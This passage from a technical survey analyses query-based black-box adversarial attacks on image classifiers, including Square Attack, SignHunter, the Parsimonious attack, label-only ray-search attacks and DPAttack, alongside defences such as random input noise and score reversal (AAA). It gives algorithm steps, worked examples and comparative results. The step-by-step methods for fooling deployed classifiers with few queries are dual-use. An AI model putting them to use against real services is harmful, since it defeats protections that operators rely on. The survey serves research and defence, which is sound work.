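SimBA never tries a direction twice, and the changed image holds the results of its earlier queries. If the gradient stays constant and its components are roughly normally distributed, the total change after $T$ steps has a cosine of about $\sqrt{2T/(\pi d)}$ with the helpful direction. Half of the steps need a second query because the first try fails, so 1,000 queries allow about 667 steps, which gives a cosine of 0.053 for a 224-pixel image. The running sum in the Bandits attack would reach about 0.058 with the same number of queries and without tiling. A separate memory of past measurements therefore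 adds little accuracy in this idealised case.

In the SimBA paper's own test on ResNet-50, SimBA succeeded on 98.6% of images with a mean of 1,665 queries, and Bandits succeeded on 80.5% with a mean of 5,251. But the two attacks had different limits on the size of their changes. Bandits' changes had an average ℓ2 length of 5.00, which suggests a fixed limit of 5. SimBA's averaged 3.98, but its 10,000 steps of 0.2 can reach an ℓ2 length of 20, so it could succeed on hard images by making larger changes.

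*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) compared SimBA and Bandits under an ℓ2 limit of 5, and their order mostly reversed. The wave version of SimBA failed on 12.7% of images against ResNet-50 and 35.5% against Inception-v3, while Bandits failed on 6.8% and 9.8%. SimBA did better only on VGG16, where it failed on 7.9% and Bandits on 10.2%. With steps of 0.2, SimBA reaches the limit after 625 accepted steps, and it can't undo a poor step because all its directions are perpendicular.

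### Square Attack: random squares that shrink

Square Attack also picks its changes at random, but it can overwrite earlier ones. Under an ℓ∞ limit, it works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour in each stripe by $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ at random.
2. Choose a square size from a fixed schedule. On a 224-pixel image, the side shrinks from 50 pixels to 3 over 10,000 queries.
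3. Put the square at a random position and choose a random sign for each colour. Set every value in the square to the clean value plus or minus $\varepsilon$ accordingly.
4. Submit the image, and keep the change if the margin loss falls. Then go back to the second step.

The attack keeps only the current image's loss as reward information. It relies on the assumption that large changes in compact regions often help, rather than on predictable rewards.

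Andriushchenko and colleagues justify the square shape by how convolutional networks process images. The first layer applies small filters to every part of the image, and a change affects a filter's output most when it covers the whole filter. A 6 × 6 square of 36 changed pixels fully covers 16 positions of a 3 × 3 filter, while a 3 × 12 rectangle with the same number of pixels covers only ten. Convolution can't be the whole explanation, though, because Tariolle and Yger later found that Square Attack succeeded on all 100 test images against the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

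An ablation on ResNet-50 measured how much each design choice helps. All versions succeeded on every image, with these mean query counts:

| Shape of the change | Signs | Start | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | One per value | Stripes | 401 |
| Square | One per value | Stripes | 153 |
| Square | One per colour | Random noise | 91 |
| Square | One per colour | Stripes | 73 |

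The shape and signs of the proposal alone make the attack more than five times as efficient, without any learning from rewards. The stripes also matter, because the median on VGG16 was one query, which means the stripes alone fooled the classifier on at least half of the images.

The size schedule seems less important. Wang tried two other schedules on ResNet-50, and they took a mean of 74 and 92 queries, compared with 78 for the original. Changing 16 squares at once raised the mean to 194.

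Andriushchenko and colleagues also prove that a variant of the attack converges: the smallest expected gradient norm along its path shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ iterations. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and no perturbation limit. It also requires that some proposals have a component along the gradient, whatever that gradient is, which squares of a single sign don't guarantee. If the gradient alternated between +1 and −1 like a chessboard, its values would cancel within every square with an even side length. The variant therefore gives each value in the square its own sign, but in the ablation it needed twice as many queries as the final attack.

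### SignHunter: from the whole image to single values

SignHunter flips the signs of all coordinates, then of each half, then of each quarter, and so on in a fixed order. It reverses any flip that lowers the attacker's objective.

If the gradient is (4, −1, −2, −3) and the starting guess is all plus signs, the slope along the guess is 4 − 1 − 2 − 3 = −2, while the best possible slope is 10.

| Flip | Signs tested | Slope | Decision |
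|---|---|---|---|
| All | −, −, −, − | 2 | Keep |
| First half | +, +, −, − | 8 | Keep |
| Second half | +, +, +, + | −2 | Reverse |
| First value | −, +, −, − | 0 | Reverse |
| Second value | +, −, −, − | 10 | Keep |

After three queries, including the one for the starting guess, the search has found a slope of 8 out of 10. The second coordinate still has the wrong sign because its larger neighbour determined the sign chosen for both. A later flip corrects it.

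SignHunter can test one group of signs at a time because the directional derivative of the loss is a sum with one term for each coordinate, a property that Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly call separability. Flipping one group then never changes the reward for flipping another, which is a stronger assumption than slowly varying rewards. It holds for very small changes, but SignHunter tests its guesses at the full perturbation limit. Its guarantee of matching FGSM requires the linear approximation of the loss to be accurate at that distance, which may not be true for a real classifier. The attack can still make progress without separability, because it keeps a flip only if the measured loss increases.

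SignHunter groups consecutive coordinates, which usually form horizontal bands in a stored image, although Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly state that the attack uses no data-dependent prior. In Andriushchenko and colleagues' test against Inception-v3, it averaged 471 queries. By then, it is flipping groups of about 1,050 values, which form bands one to four rows high depending on how the image stores its colours. The attack therefore benefits if neighbouring pixels have similar gradient signs, though this isn't an explicit part of its design.

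### Greedy search with old gains as upper bounds

The Parsimonious attack does keep past rewards, but it doesn't use them as predictions. Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, limit every block to $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, because gradient attacks with full access to the classifier mostly end at these extremes. The problem is then to choose the set $S$ of blocks that get $+\varepsilon$. If $F(S)$ is the attacker's objective, the gain from adding block $e$ is

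$$\Delta(e \mid S) = F(S \cup \{e\}) - F(S).$$

A plain greedy search measures the gain from adding each remaining block, adds the best one, and repeats. With 192 blocks, the first two additions would take almost 400 queries.

Lazy greedy search saves most of these queries if $F$ is submodular, meaning that a block's gain never rises as the set grows:

$$\Delta(e \mid A) \ge \Delta(e \mid B) \quad \text{whenever } A \subseteq B.$$

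An old gain is then an upper bound on the current one. Suppose three blocks have these gains:

| Block | Gain at the start | After adding A, submodular | After adding A, not submodular |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | – | – |
| B | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The attack adds A first. B now has the highest recorded gain, so the attack measures it again and gets 0.06. In the submodular case, C's gain can't exceed its old value of 0.05, so B is the better choice and the attack doesn't need to measure C again. If B had fallen to 0.03, the attack would have put it back on the list and measured C next.

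In the last column, the gain for C has doubled. The attack still measures only B and adds it, although C would have been better. This mistake only changes the order, because the attack measures C next. A wrong bound can do more harm when it ends the search. Suppose the gain recorded for C at the start was −0.03 and B has fallen to −0.02. Since −0.02 is above every other recorded gain and isn't positive, the attack stops adding blocks, even though adding C would now gain 0.10.

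Moon and colleagues use a linear classifier with two inputs and the loss $\log(1 + e^{x_1 + x_2})$ to show that attack objectives needn't be submodular. Both inputs start at −1, and the attack may raise each to +1. Raising the second input gains 0.57 if the first is still at −1, but 1.43 if the first has already been raised. The gains differ because the loss is curved, not because the inputs interact inside the classifier. If the objective were the score $x_1 + x_2$, each change would gain 2 in either order.

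The full attack works from coarse blocks to fine ones:

1. Start with 32-pixel blocks on a 256-pixel grid, all at $-\varepsilon$, and take them in batches of 64.
2. Within each batch, add blocks by lazy greedy search, then use the same method to remove any whose return to $-\varepsilon$ would help.
3. After the last batch, split every block into four and repeat.

Moon and colleagues prove a bound on how far a search that alternates between adding and removing blocks can fall short of the best set. For a submodular, non-negative objective, either the final set or its complement achieves at least a third of the best value. Otherwise, the bound subtracts a penalty from the best value, equal to the strongest reinforcement between any two blocks multiplied by a number that grows with the square of the block count. If the final and best sets each contain half of the 192 blocks and share 48, that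 multiplier is 9,168. Even if only one pair of blocks reinforced each other, by 0.001, the penalty could be about 9, which is probably enough to make the bound useless for a cross-entropy loss. The published attack also makes only one pass at each block size, so it may not reach the local optimum that the theorem requires.

The method's practical results are a better argument for it. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, greedy search reached about the same loss as projected gradient ascent with the true gradient.

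### Results under common limits

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared several attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images at ε = 0.05, with a budget of 10,000 queries. Each cell gives the success rate and the mean number of queries per successful attack. The result for the Parsimonious attack comes from its own paper.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 96.6%, 957 | 98.6%, 727 | 98.0%, 394 |
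| Parsimonious | 98.5%, 722 | – | – |
| SignHunter | 99.0%, 471 | 99.9%, 129 | 99.7%, 95 |
| Square Attack | 99.7%, 197 | 100%, 73 | 100%, 31 |

Bandits, the only attack here that keeps a running gradient estimate, has the lowest success rate and the highest mean query count on every classifier. SignHunter loses some of its advantage under an ℓ2 limit. In Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's own ℓ2 test on ImageNet, Bandits was more efficient once the required success rate exceeded about 35%. SignHunter changes every input value by the same amount, which an ℓ2 limit of 5 restricts to less than 0.01 for an Inception-v3 image.

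Poor tuning doesn't fully explain the results for Bandits. Moon and colleagues tuned it for targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with a budget of 100,000 queries, and it still did worse than NES, which discards its estimate after every step. Bandits succeeded on 92.3% of images with a mean of 26,421 queries, NES on 99.7% with 16,284, and the Parsimonious attack on 99.9% with 7,485.

The experiments also included a CIFAR-10 classifier that had undergone adversarial training, meaning its training data included adversarial images. With a budget of 20,000 queries, the Parsimonious attack succeeded on 48.0% of images, Bandits on 38.6% and NES on 29.5%. A 20-step gradient attack with full access to the model succeeded on 47.2%.

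Some defended classifiers resist gradient attacks only because their local gradients are misleading, a problem known as gradient masking. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested an MNIST classifier trained against ℓ∞ changes, using an ℓ2 limit of 2. The classifier labelled 95.9% of images correctly under SignHunter, 87.6% under SimBA and 80.1% under Bandits, but only 16.7% under Square Attack. SimBA and Bandits both did poorly, although only Bandits keeps a gradient estimate. Both use small changes to evaluate directions, so Square Attack's larger jumps probably matter more here than whether an attack keeps such an estimate.

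### Pursuing one rival class

In a May 2026 study accepted as a poster at the French machine-learning conference CAp 2026, Tariolle and Yger tested SimBA, Square Attack and Bandits. They wanted to know whether untargeted attacks waste queries by slightly raising the scores of many rival classes. Their method, Opportunistic Target Selection (OTS), starts the attack without a target. After a short time, it picks the strongest rival class and targets it until the attack succeeds or the query budget runs out.

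The main test ran each attack on 100 images against each of five ImageNet classifiers. Each attack ran in three ways: without a target, with OTS, and with an "oracle" target, the class that the untargeted attack eventually reached. There were 4,500 runs in total. Square Attack used cross-entropy instead of its usual margin loss. The table gives success rates on two of the classifiers.

| Attack | ResNet-50, untargeted | ResNet-50, OTS | ViT-B/16, untargeted | ViT-B/16, OTS |
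|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 43% | 70% | 46% | 52% |
| Square Attack, cross-entropy | 81% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Bandits | 25% | 24% | 28% | 24% |

OTS helps SimBA and Square Attack because their losses depend only on the true class. Once the attack has a target, it also raises the score of one competing class, much as the margin loss does. OTS didn't change Square Attack's success rate on ResNet-50 when the attack used the margin loss.

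Targeting a random class cut the success rate on ResNet-50 to 14% for SimBA and 53% for Square Attack. Targeting the clean image's second-ranked class from the start did almost as well as OTS, so the attacker can usually identify a good target with one query.

Tariolle and Yger argue that Bandits gains nothing because its gradient estimate already gives it a consistent direction. Their averages suggest another explanation. Bandits averaged 3,254 iterations over its 500 untargeted runs, 314 of which failed. If each failure counts as the full 5,000 iterations, the 186 successes averaged only about 306. Bandits evidently succeeded early or not at all, which left few images on which a better direction could have helped. Tariolle and Yger give the same explanation for why OTS didn't help on adversarially trained classifiers, where SimBA succeeded on 22–28% of images and Square Attack on 56–70%.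 They didn't run Bandits on those classifiers.

### Why 25% is not a fair score for Bandits

SimBA and Square Attack had 10,000 iterations each, but Bandits had only 5,000. The study counts one query per Bandits iteration, whereas Ilyas and colleagues' published algorithm uses two. If the 2026 code also uses two, Bandits had as many queries as Square Attack. If it uses one, it isn't the original algorithm. Bandits' successes came early, which suggests that more iterations alone would have helped it little. SimBA's successes took about 3,170 iterations on average, and it would have had fewer of them with a cap of 5,000.

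Bandits had much higher success rates on ResNet-50 in other tests. At ε = 0.05 and with 10,000 queries, it succeeded 96.9% of the time in Huang and colleagues' 2020 comparison, 98.6% in Andriushchenko and colleagues' and 96.6% in Wang's. Tariolle and Yger used a smaller limit, 8/255 or about 0.031, but that is unlikely to explain a drop to 25%. When Moon and colleagues retuned Bandits for each limit on Inception-v3, its success rate was 94.9% at 0.05, 91.3% at 0.03 and 72.4% at 0.01.

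The settings are a more likely cause. Moon and colleagues found that Bandits' results varied considerably with its settings, and Tariolle and Yger report no tuning of the attack. The classifiers may also differ, because they came from the torchvision library, which distributes two differently trained versions of ResNet-50. The study is good evidence about adding a target to SimBA or to Square Attack with cross-entropy, but it doesn't reliably show that either attack beats a well-tuned Bandits by the margins in the table.

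Zheng and colleagues avoid some of these problems in BlackboxBench by running all their attacks in a single codebase. The best score-based attack in their tests, MCG, uses a surrogate, so its lead doesn't show whether reward memory helps. They also found ViT-B/16 and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-T more resistant to query-based attacks than ResNet-50 and VGG-19, and attributed this to smoother decision boundaries. Tariolle and Yger's results don't consistently follow that pattern, since Square Attack with cross-entropy did better on ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50.

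### Has any test isolated reward memory?

Testing whether past rewards help requires comparing two attacks that differ only in whether they use them. Most published comparisons change several things at once. Bandits carries its gradient estimate from one step to the next and NES doesn't, but Bandits also moves the image after every two queries instead of every 100. Square Attack has no memory, and it also differs from Bandits in its starting image, step size and loss.

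Under the same ε and query budget on ResNet-50, two block attacks, CorrAttack-Flip and Square Attack, have published means of 150 and 73 queries, both with 100% success. The tests used different images and possibly different network weights, but Square Attack's test was probably not easier, because Bandits needed at least as many queries in it as in CorrAttack's. High efficiency therefore doesn't require a learned reward model, though Square Attack might do even better if it learned where to put its squares.

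Cheng and colleagues ran the cleanest test so far, on MNIST, where reusing the previous gradient estimate cut the median number of queries by 38% or 64%, depending on the step size. This shows that memory can help a gradient attack on small images, but they didn't test whether an attacker can learn which blocks of a photograph to change.

Square Attack would be a convenient base for such a test. One version would choose positions at random, as the attack does now, and another would favour regions where earlier squares had lowered the loss. A third would use the same records but assign them to the wrong regions, to check that any gain came from the rewards and not from repeatedly choosing the same places. All three would need the same stripes, square sizes and acceptance rule. For the Parsimonious attack, the equivalent test would compare ordering by recorded gains with random ordering.

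## Attacks that see only the predicted label

A label-only attacker who tries each of CorrAttack's 147 blocks on the dog photograph may see the label "dog" every time, even if some of the changes lower the margin loss. If the reward is 1 for a wrong label and 0 otherwise, every arm has then earned 0, and the rewards give a bandit algorithm no basis for choosing among them. The first reward of 1 ends the attack, so it can't guide the search either.

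The rotation attack on point clouds used the same reward, but it could apply what it learned on one object to the next. An attacker with a single image needs feedback that changes before the attack succeeds.

### Measuring the distance to the boundary

Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, replaced the loss with a distance. Their attack, OPT, picks a direction θ and asks how far the clean image $x_0$ has to move along it before the label changes:

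$$g(\theta) = \min\left\{\lambda > 0 : \text{label}\left(x_0 + \lambda\,\frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}\right) \neq y\right\}.$$

For a targeted attack, $g(θ)$ is instead the distance along direction θ at which the classifier first predicts the target label. Turning θ slightly usually changes $g$ only slightly, so the attacker can search for directions with shorter distances. The attack succeeds when it finds a direction whose distance is within the perturbation limit ε, though its earlier queries may lie far outside the ε-ball.

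Binary search measures the distance. Suppose the boundary is 10.3 away in some direction:

| Query | Distance tried | Label | Boundary lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | wolf | 0 and 16 |
| 2 | 8 | dog | 8 and 16 |
| 3 | 12 | wolf | 8 and 12 |
| 4 | 10 | dog | 10 and 12 |
| 5 | 11 | wolf | 10 and 11 |
| 6 | 10.5 | wolf | 10 and 10.5 |
| 7 | 10.25 | dog | 10.25 and 10.5 |

Seven queries locate the boundary to within 0.25, and each further query halves the interval.

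Comparing two directions takes far fewer queries than measuring a distance. The attacker can submit the image at distance 10.5 along a second direction, and if the classifier returns "dog", that direction is no better. Rossi (2022), in *DeltaBound Attack*, puts the usual number of queries at four to eight for measuring a distance and one for a comparison. Both measuring and comparing can miss a closer boundary if the ray passes through a thin "wolf" region and back into "dog".

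### From a random walk to discrete search

The first label-only attack, the Boundary Attack of 2018, starts from an image the classifier already mislabels. It takes random steps along the decision boundary and moves towards the clean image while keeping the label wrong. In *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) say the attack is inefficient because it ignores information from past queries.

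OPT instead estimates the gradient of $g$ by finite differences along 20 random directions, measuring a distance for each. Against ResNet-50, it reached an average ℓ2 distance of 4.71 with about 127,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack reached 5.98 with about 123,000.

Its successor, Sign-OPT, only asks whether each random shift of θ makes the distance longer or shorter, which takes one query. It then adds up the random directions with the resulting signs. This loses the size of each slope, but Xu and colleagues give a formula that shows how little that matters. With $q$ perpendicular random directions in $d$ dimensions, the expected squared cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is

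$$\frac{1}{d}\left(\frac{2}{\pi}(q-1) + 1\right).$$

For 200 directions this is about $128/d$, compared with $200/d$ for exact slopes. But each slope takes four to eight queries to measure, so 200 queries would measure only 25 to 50 slopes and give at most $50/d$. The signs therefore give at least two and a half times as much per query.

HopSkipJump (2020) takes an image on the decision boundary and queries the classifier on copies with small random perturbations. The classifier gives roughly half of these copies the original label, so the answers are informative. The attack reverses the perturbations that produced the original label, then averages all of them to approximate the direction perpendicular to the boundary. It steps in that direction and uses binary search to return to the boundary, closer to the clean image.

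RayS (Chen and Gu, 2020) doesn't estimate a gradient. It considers only directions that move every pixel value up or down by the same amount, so its distance to the decision boundary is an ℓ∞ distance. Starting with every value moving up, it flips the signs of large blocks and then smaller ones, much as SignHunter does. It first tests each flip with one query at the shortest boundary distance found so far, and searches for the new boundary only if the flip helps. If the shortest distance so far is 0.20, the search takes about eight more queries to locate the new boundary to within 0.001.

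### What stays fixed and what moves

Every ray starts at the same clean image. If the classifier is deterministic, $g$ is therefore a fixed function, and a distance measured at the start of the attack is still correct at the end. Treating each direction as an arm would thus give stationary rewards but far too many arms, as would treating each complete perturbation as an arm in a score-based attack.

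The benefit of changing the current direction is not fixed. Suppose RayS divides the image into two halves, with these boundary distances:

| | Second half up | Second half down |
|---|---|---|
| First half up | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| First half down | 0.22 | 0.11 |

RayS starts with both halves up, rejects flipping the first half, and accepts flipping the second. Flipping the first half would now shorten the distance from 0.15 to 0.11. The earlier rejection no longer predicts the flip's effect, even though none of the four distances has changed.

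Gradient estimates can go out of date too. Sign-OPT estimates a gradient at its current search direction, and HopSkipJump estimates one at its current boundary point. On a curved boundary, these gradients change as the attack moves, so both attacks make new estimates after each step.

Xu and colleagues' ARS-OPT attack also makes new gradient estimates, but it keeps a record of the old ones in a second vector, which equals the starting direction minus a weighted sum of all the estimates. This vector resembles the running sum in Bandits. The attack makes each new estimate at a point between this vector and the current direction, then uses the estimate to update both.

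Xu and colleagues prove that the expected gap to the shortest distance shrinks like $1/T^2$ over $T$ steps "under standard assumptions". Such rates normally require a convex function. If the distances are bounded, the distance $g$ can't be convex over all directions unless it is constant, because a convex function that is bounded along an entire line is constant on that line. The theorem can therefore describe at most the search near a good direction.

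### Bayesian optimisation with labels

In *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Shukla, Sahu and colleagues (2021) designed an attack that uses the labels directly and is meant for settings that allow up to 1,000 queries. A perturbation has value 0 if it changes the label and −1 if it doesn't. As in the score-based Bayes-Attack, a Gaussian process models these values over coarse perturbations of the clean image, and the attack next tries the perturbation with the highest expected improvement.

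The attack stops at the first 0, so the Gaussian process is only ever fitted to values of −1. If its fitted mean is also −1, it predicts −1 everywhere, and the expected improvement reduces to about 0.4 times its uncertainty. The next query then goes where the uncertainty is highest, usually far from earlier queries, so the Gaussian process only spreads the queries out. Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that the values are identical in the initial phase, but in their algorithm they stay identical until the attack succeeds.

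The attack still did far better than Sign-OPT at small query budgets. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 and a budget of 1,000 queries, it succeeded on 67.5% of images against ResNet-50, using a mean of 46 queries per success. Sign-OPT succeeded on 10.3%, using a mean of 660.

The Bayesian attack's advantage over Sign-OPT comes partly from its search space. In a test with an ℓ2 limit of 20, restricting Sign-OPT to low-frequency patterns raised its success rate from 43.5% to 56.0%, compared with 66.7% for the Bayesian attack. The experiments don't include random draws from the same patterns, so they don't show whether spreading out the queries helps.

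### DPAttack: a better first direction

In January 2026, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, introduced DPAttack, which builds on RayS. It chooses its first direction without any queries:

1. Divide the image into small blocks and express each as a sum of wave patterns, from smooth to fine.
2. Measure how much the strength of each pattern varies between blocks.
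3. Add random noise to each pattern with the same variance.
4. Convert the result back to pixels and keep only the sign of each change.

On ResNet-50, the average ℓ∞ distance to the boundary was 0.078 in this direction, compared with 0.518 in RayS's starting direction. Two simpler starting directions, random coloured squares and alternating runs of signs, gave 0.091 and 0.108. Most of the gain may therefore come from giving neighbouring pixels the same sign, as Square Attack's stripes do.

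Liu and colleagues justify the design by arguing that classifiers are most sensitive to the patterns that vary most in clean images. Their measurements only partly support this. For ResNet-50, the correlation between sensitivity and variation was above 0.9 in both colour channels but 0.03 in brightness, and they found that all the classifiers were most sensitive to brightness.

DPAttack then refines the direction by flipping signs while keeping runs of equal signs together. With 8-pixel blocks, an ImageNet image has about 11,000 runs instead of 150,528 separate values. The attack tests flips in pairs. When a direction works on its own, the attack stores it for later comparison, which is safe because its boundary distance doesn't change.

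The theory supports the attack less strongly than the experiments do. One theorem guarantees that enough random sign directions will include one close to the gradient. For a CIFAR-10 image, with the constant in the bound set to 1, it takes about 15 trillion directions to have a 50% chance of finding one whose cosine with the gradient is 0.1. By another theorem, searching by runs takes fewer queries if each block of equal gradient signs overlaps few runs. Liu and colleagues measured an overlap of about one run per block for the largest gradient values in convolutional networks. But those blocks were only about one value long, and a single value always lies in exactly one run, so the measurement doesn't show that flipping the whole run would help.

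The main test used 200 ImageNet images, ResNet-50 and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. ADBA, a successor to RayS, compares pairs of flips directly. The DPAttack version shown chooses a block size for each image.

| Query budget | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
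| 5,000 | 21.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The advantage is largest at the start and nearly disappears by 1,000 queries. At the largest budget, DPAttack averaged 180 queries, compared with 249 for ADBA and 522 for RayS. Square Attack, which uses scores, averaged 73 on ResNet-50 at the same limit in its own test. If the two sets of images are similarly difficult, an untargeted attacker needs about two and a half times as many queries without scores.

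Against a large CLIP model, which matches images with text descriptions, DPAttack succeeded on 39.5% of images with 50 queries, compared with 7.5% for ADBA. Its lead was smaller against an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier, where the same version succeeded on 48.5% of images with 1,000 queries, compared with 45.0% for ADBA.

An ablation on that classifier, with 500 queries, shows that DPAttack's start and its run-based search depend on each other. ADBA's search succeeded on 45.0% of images from its usual start but on only 37.0% from DPAttack's. DPAttack's start with the run-based search succeeded on 50.5%.

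### GuidedRay: reaching a chosen class

Targeted attacks have a harder first step, because most directions never reach the target class. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, September 2026) reports tests in which RayS found no direction that reached the target class for any ImageNet image within 10,000 queries.

GuidedRay starts with a reference photograph that the classifier already assigns to the target class. It randomly alters the reference by adding noise, rotating, cropping or changing the colours, then records the sign of the difference between each pixel value and the clean image's. These signs give a direction from the clean image, and GuidedRay uses one query to test the point in that direction at the same ℓ2 distance as the altered reference. If the classifier returns the target class, GuidedRay measures the distance to the decision boundary and continues with RayS's search.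 Otherwise, it tries another alteration.

This phase ends at the first success, so the choice of alteration again has no earlier reward to learn from, as it would in a bandit problem. GuidedRay chooses alterations at random and relies on their variety. In a test on CIFAR-10, Yuan and colleagues compared sets of 200 directions. Individual directions worked about equally often in the least varied sets (38%) and the most varied (40%). But because similar directions tend to fail together, only 73% of the least varied sets contained a working direction, compared with 98% of the most varied.

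Bounce, like HopSkipJump, estimates the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary. The main experiment used 1,000 images per dataset, with ResNet-50 for the two CIFAR datasets and DenseNet-121 for ImageNet. All the attacks except RayS received one reference image. Each cell gives the success rates within 1,000 and 5,000 queries.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.03 | CIFAR-100, ε = 0.03 | ImageNet, ε = 0.2 |
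|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 8.7%, 51.8% | 1.4%, 16.6% | 18.3%, 35.5% |
| Bounce | 10.8%, 69.5% | 1.8%, 26.1% | 15.6%, 29.0% |
| RayS | 14.1%, 38.9% | 0.6%, 3.0% | 0%, 0% |
| GuidedRay | 31.3%, 81.0% | 5.3%, 30.4% | 24.6%, 40.2% |

On ImageNet, finding the first direction is the main obstacle. GuidedRay found one for only 42.0% of images within 10,000 queries, barely more than the 40.2% it solved within 5,000. Part of the difficulty is that GuidedRay uses only the sign of each pixel difference, so it may leave the target class. HopSkipJump can avoid this by starting at the reference image itself. Increasing the number of reference images to 30 raised GuidedRay's success rate to 77.4%.

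The reported results leave it unclear how well the one-query test works. Yuan and colleagues say it accepted 47.2% of directions from unaltered ImageNet references. But when they checked 200 points along each direction from these references, only 10.1% of the directions reached the target. These results conflict unless the experiments differed, for example in how they treated pixel values outside the valid range.

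GuidedRay succeeded on 5.7% of images within 5,000 queries against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, and no other attack tested exceeded 1.3%. Its untargeted version, which needs no reference, was within about one percentage point of RayS on ImageNet.

The ImageNet limit of 0.2 is four times the usual 0.05, so the changes can be much more visible. CorrAttack-Flip, which uses the network's scores, reached the target class on 99.4% of images against the same network within 10,000 queries, with a limit of 0.05. Having only labels appears to handicap targeted attacks much more than untargeted ones.

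## Defences that alter the returned scores or track queries

Query attacks usually assume that the classifier's answer is exact and depends only on the submitted image. Byun, Go and Kim (2021) point out this assumption in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* and show that a little randomness can defeat many attacks. Added noise makes each reward unreliable. A service can also alter the scores so that real progress looks like failure, or compare each query with earlier ones and block accounts that send many similar images.

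### Random noise

In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) add fresh Gaussian noise to every submitted image before classifying it. Instead of $f(x)$, the attacker receives

$$f(x + \nu v), \qquad v \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

where $\nu$ sets the size of the noise.

Suppose a step lowers the margin loss by 0.01 and the noise in each answer has a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between two answers then has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2, or about 0.071, so a single comparison correctly shows the improvement only about 56% of the time. Averaging over $n$ pairs divides the standard deviation by √n. With about 200 pairs, or 400 queries, the standard error falls to 0.005 and the comparison is right about 98% of the time, but a budget of 10,000 queries allows only 25 such comparisons.

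Larger steps are easier to judge. If the step lowered the loss by 0.1, two pairs would be as reliable as 200 were before. Qin and colleagues find that the defence's effectiveness depends on the ratio of the service's noise to the size of the attacker's probes. The attacker can use larger probes, but these measure the slope less accurately. In one ImageNet test, raising the probe size from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the attacks' failure rate from about 5% to 22.8% for NES and 25.7% for Bandits.

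Noise also causes errors in greedy attacks that store the lowest loss seen so far. If such an attack tries 100 candidates that are no better than the current image, the lowest loss returned will be about 0.125 too low on average. The attack would then reject a real improvement of 0.01 about 99% of the time, unless it measured the current image's loss again.

Qin and colleagues tested the defence on ResNet-50 with $\nu = 0.02$, an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 and 10,000 queries. They tuned the probe size for each attack and let each attack average up to ten outputs per image.

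| Attack | Failure rate, no defence | Failure rate, random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 0% | 10.1% |
| NES | 0% | 24.5% |
| SignHunter | 3% | 31.4% |
| Bandits | 2% | 53.6% |
| Parsimonious | 0% | 54.0% |

Bandits and the Parsimonious attack, which both reuse old measurements, were weakened most. They differ from the other attacks in too many ways to attribute this to the reuse alone.

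Averaging helps some attacks more than others. In a separate ImageNet test with the same noise and a fixed budget of 10,000 queries, averaging ten answers per image lowered Square Attack's failure rate from 35.3% to 17.1% and Bandits' from 60.4% to 49.0%. NES did slightly worse with averaging because it had fewer queries left for changing the image.

The noise has the same distribution in every round, so the reward for each complete perturbation remains stationary. An attacker can therefore learn more by repeating a query and averaging the scores, whereas repetition reveals nothing new about a deterministic classifier. However, this average converges to the mean score over noisy copies of the image, which may differ from the score without noise.

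Honest users lose some accuracy. With $\nu = 0.02$, ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.9% to 73.0%, and a CIFAR-10 network's fell from 96.6% to 93.6%. A user who submits the same photograph twice may also get two different labels.

*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) avoids this by multiplying all the logits by the same random positive number, which never changes their order. But the confidence scores become much less informative. If "dog" leads "wolf" by 2 logits and the other classes are negligible, a factor between 0.5 and 10 can give "dog" a returned probability anywhere from 0.73 to almost 1.

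### Making progress look like failure

*Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, or AAA, by Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), changes the scores after classification and aims to keep the predicted label. Its linear version divides the margin loss, computed from logits, into intervals of length τ and reverses the direction within each one. With the default settings, a true loss $L$ becomes

$$D(L) = 2\left\lfloor \frac{L}{\tau} \right\rfloor \tau + \tau - L,$$

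where the brackets mean rounding down. With τ = 6, a true loss of 5 becomes 1 and a true loss of 4 becomes 2. An attacker who lowers the true loss from 5 to 4 therefore sees it rise and rejects the change.

AAA also adjusts the confidence scores to match how often the classifier is right. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 3.5 to 2.5 percentage points, and the processing time per image rose from 1.02 to 1.16 milliseconds. The scores can still rank images in the wrong order even when the average gap is small. For example, if two photographs have true losses of 4 and 5, the formula gives the higher score to the one the classifier is less sure about.

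After 2,500 queries of Square Attack at ε = 8/255, an undefended CIFAR-10 network classified 0.1% of images correctly, compared with 80.6% for the same network with AAA. Under Bandits, the figures were 41.0% and 78.4%. Bandits was a weak test on ImageNet, where ε was 4/255. It lowered an undefended WideResNet-50's accuracy only from 77.1% to 65.8%, compared with 70.5% under attack with AAA.

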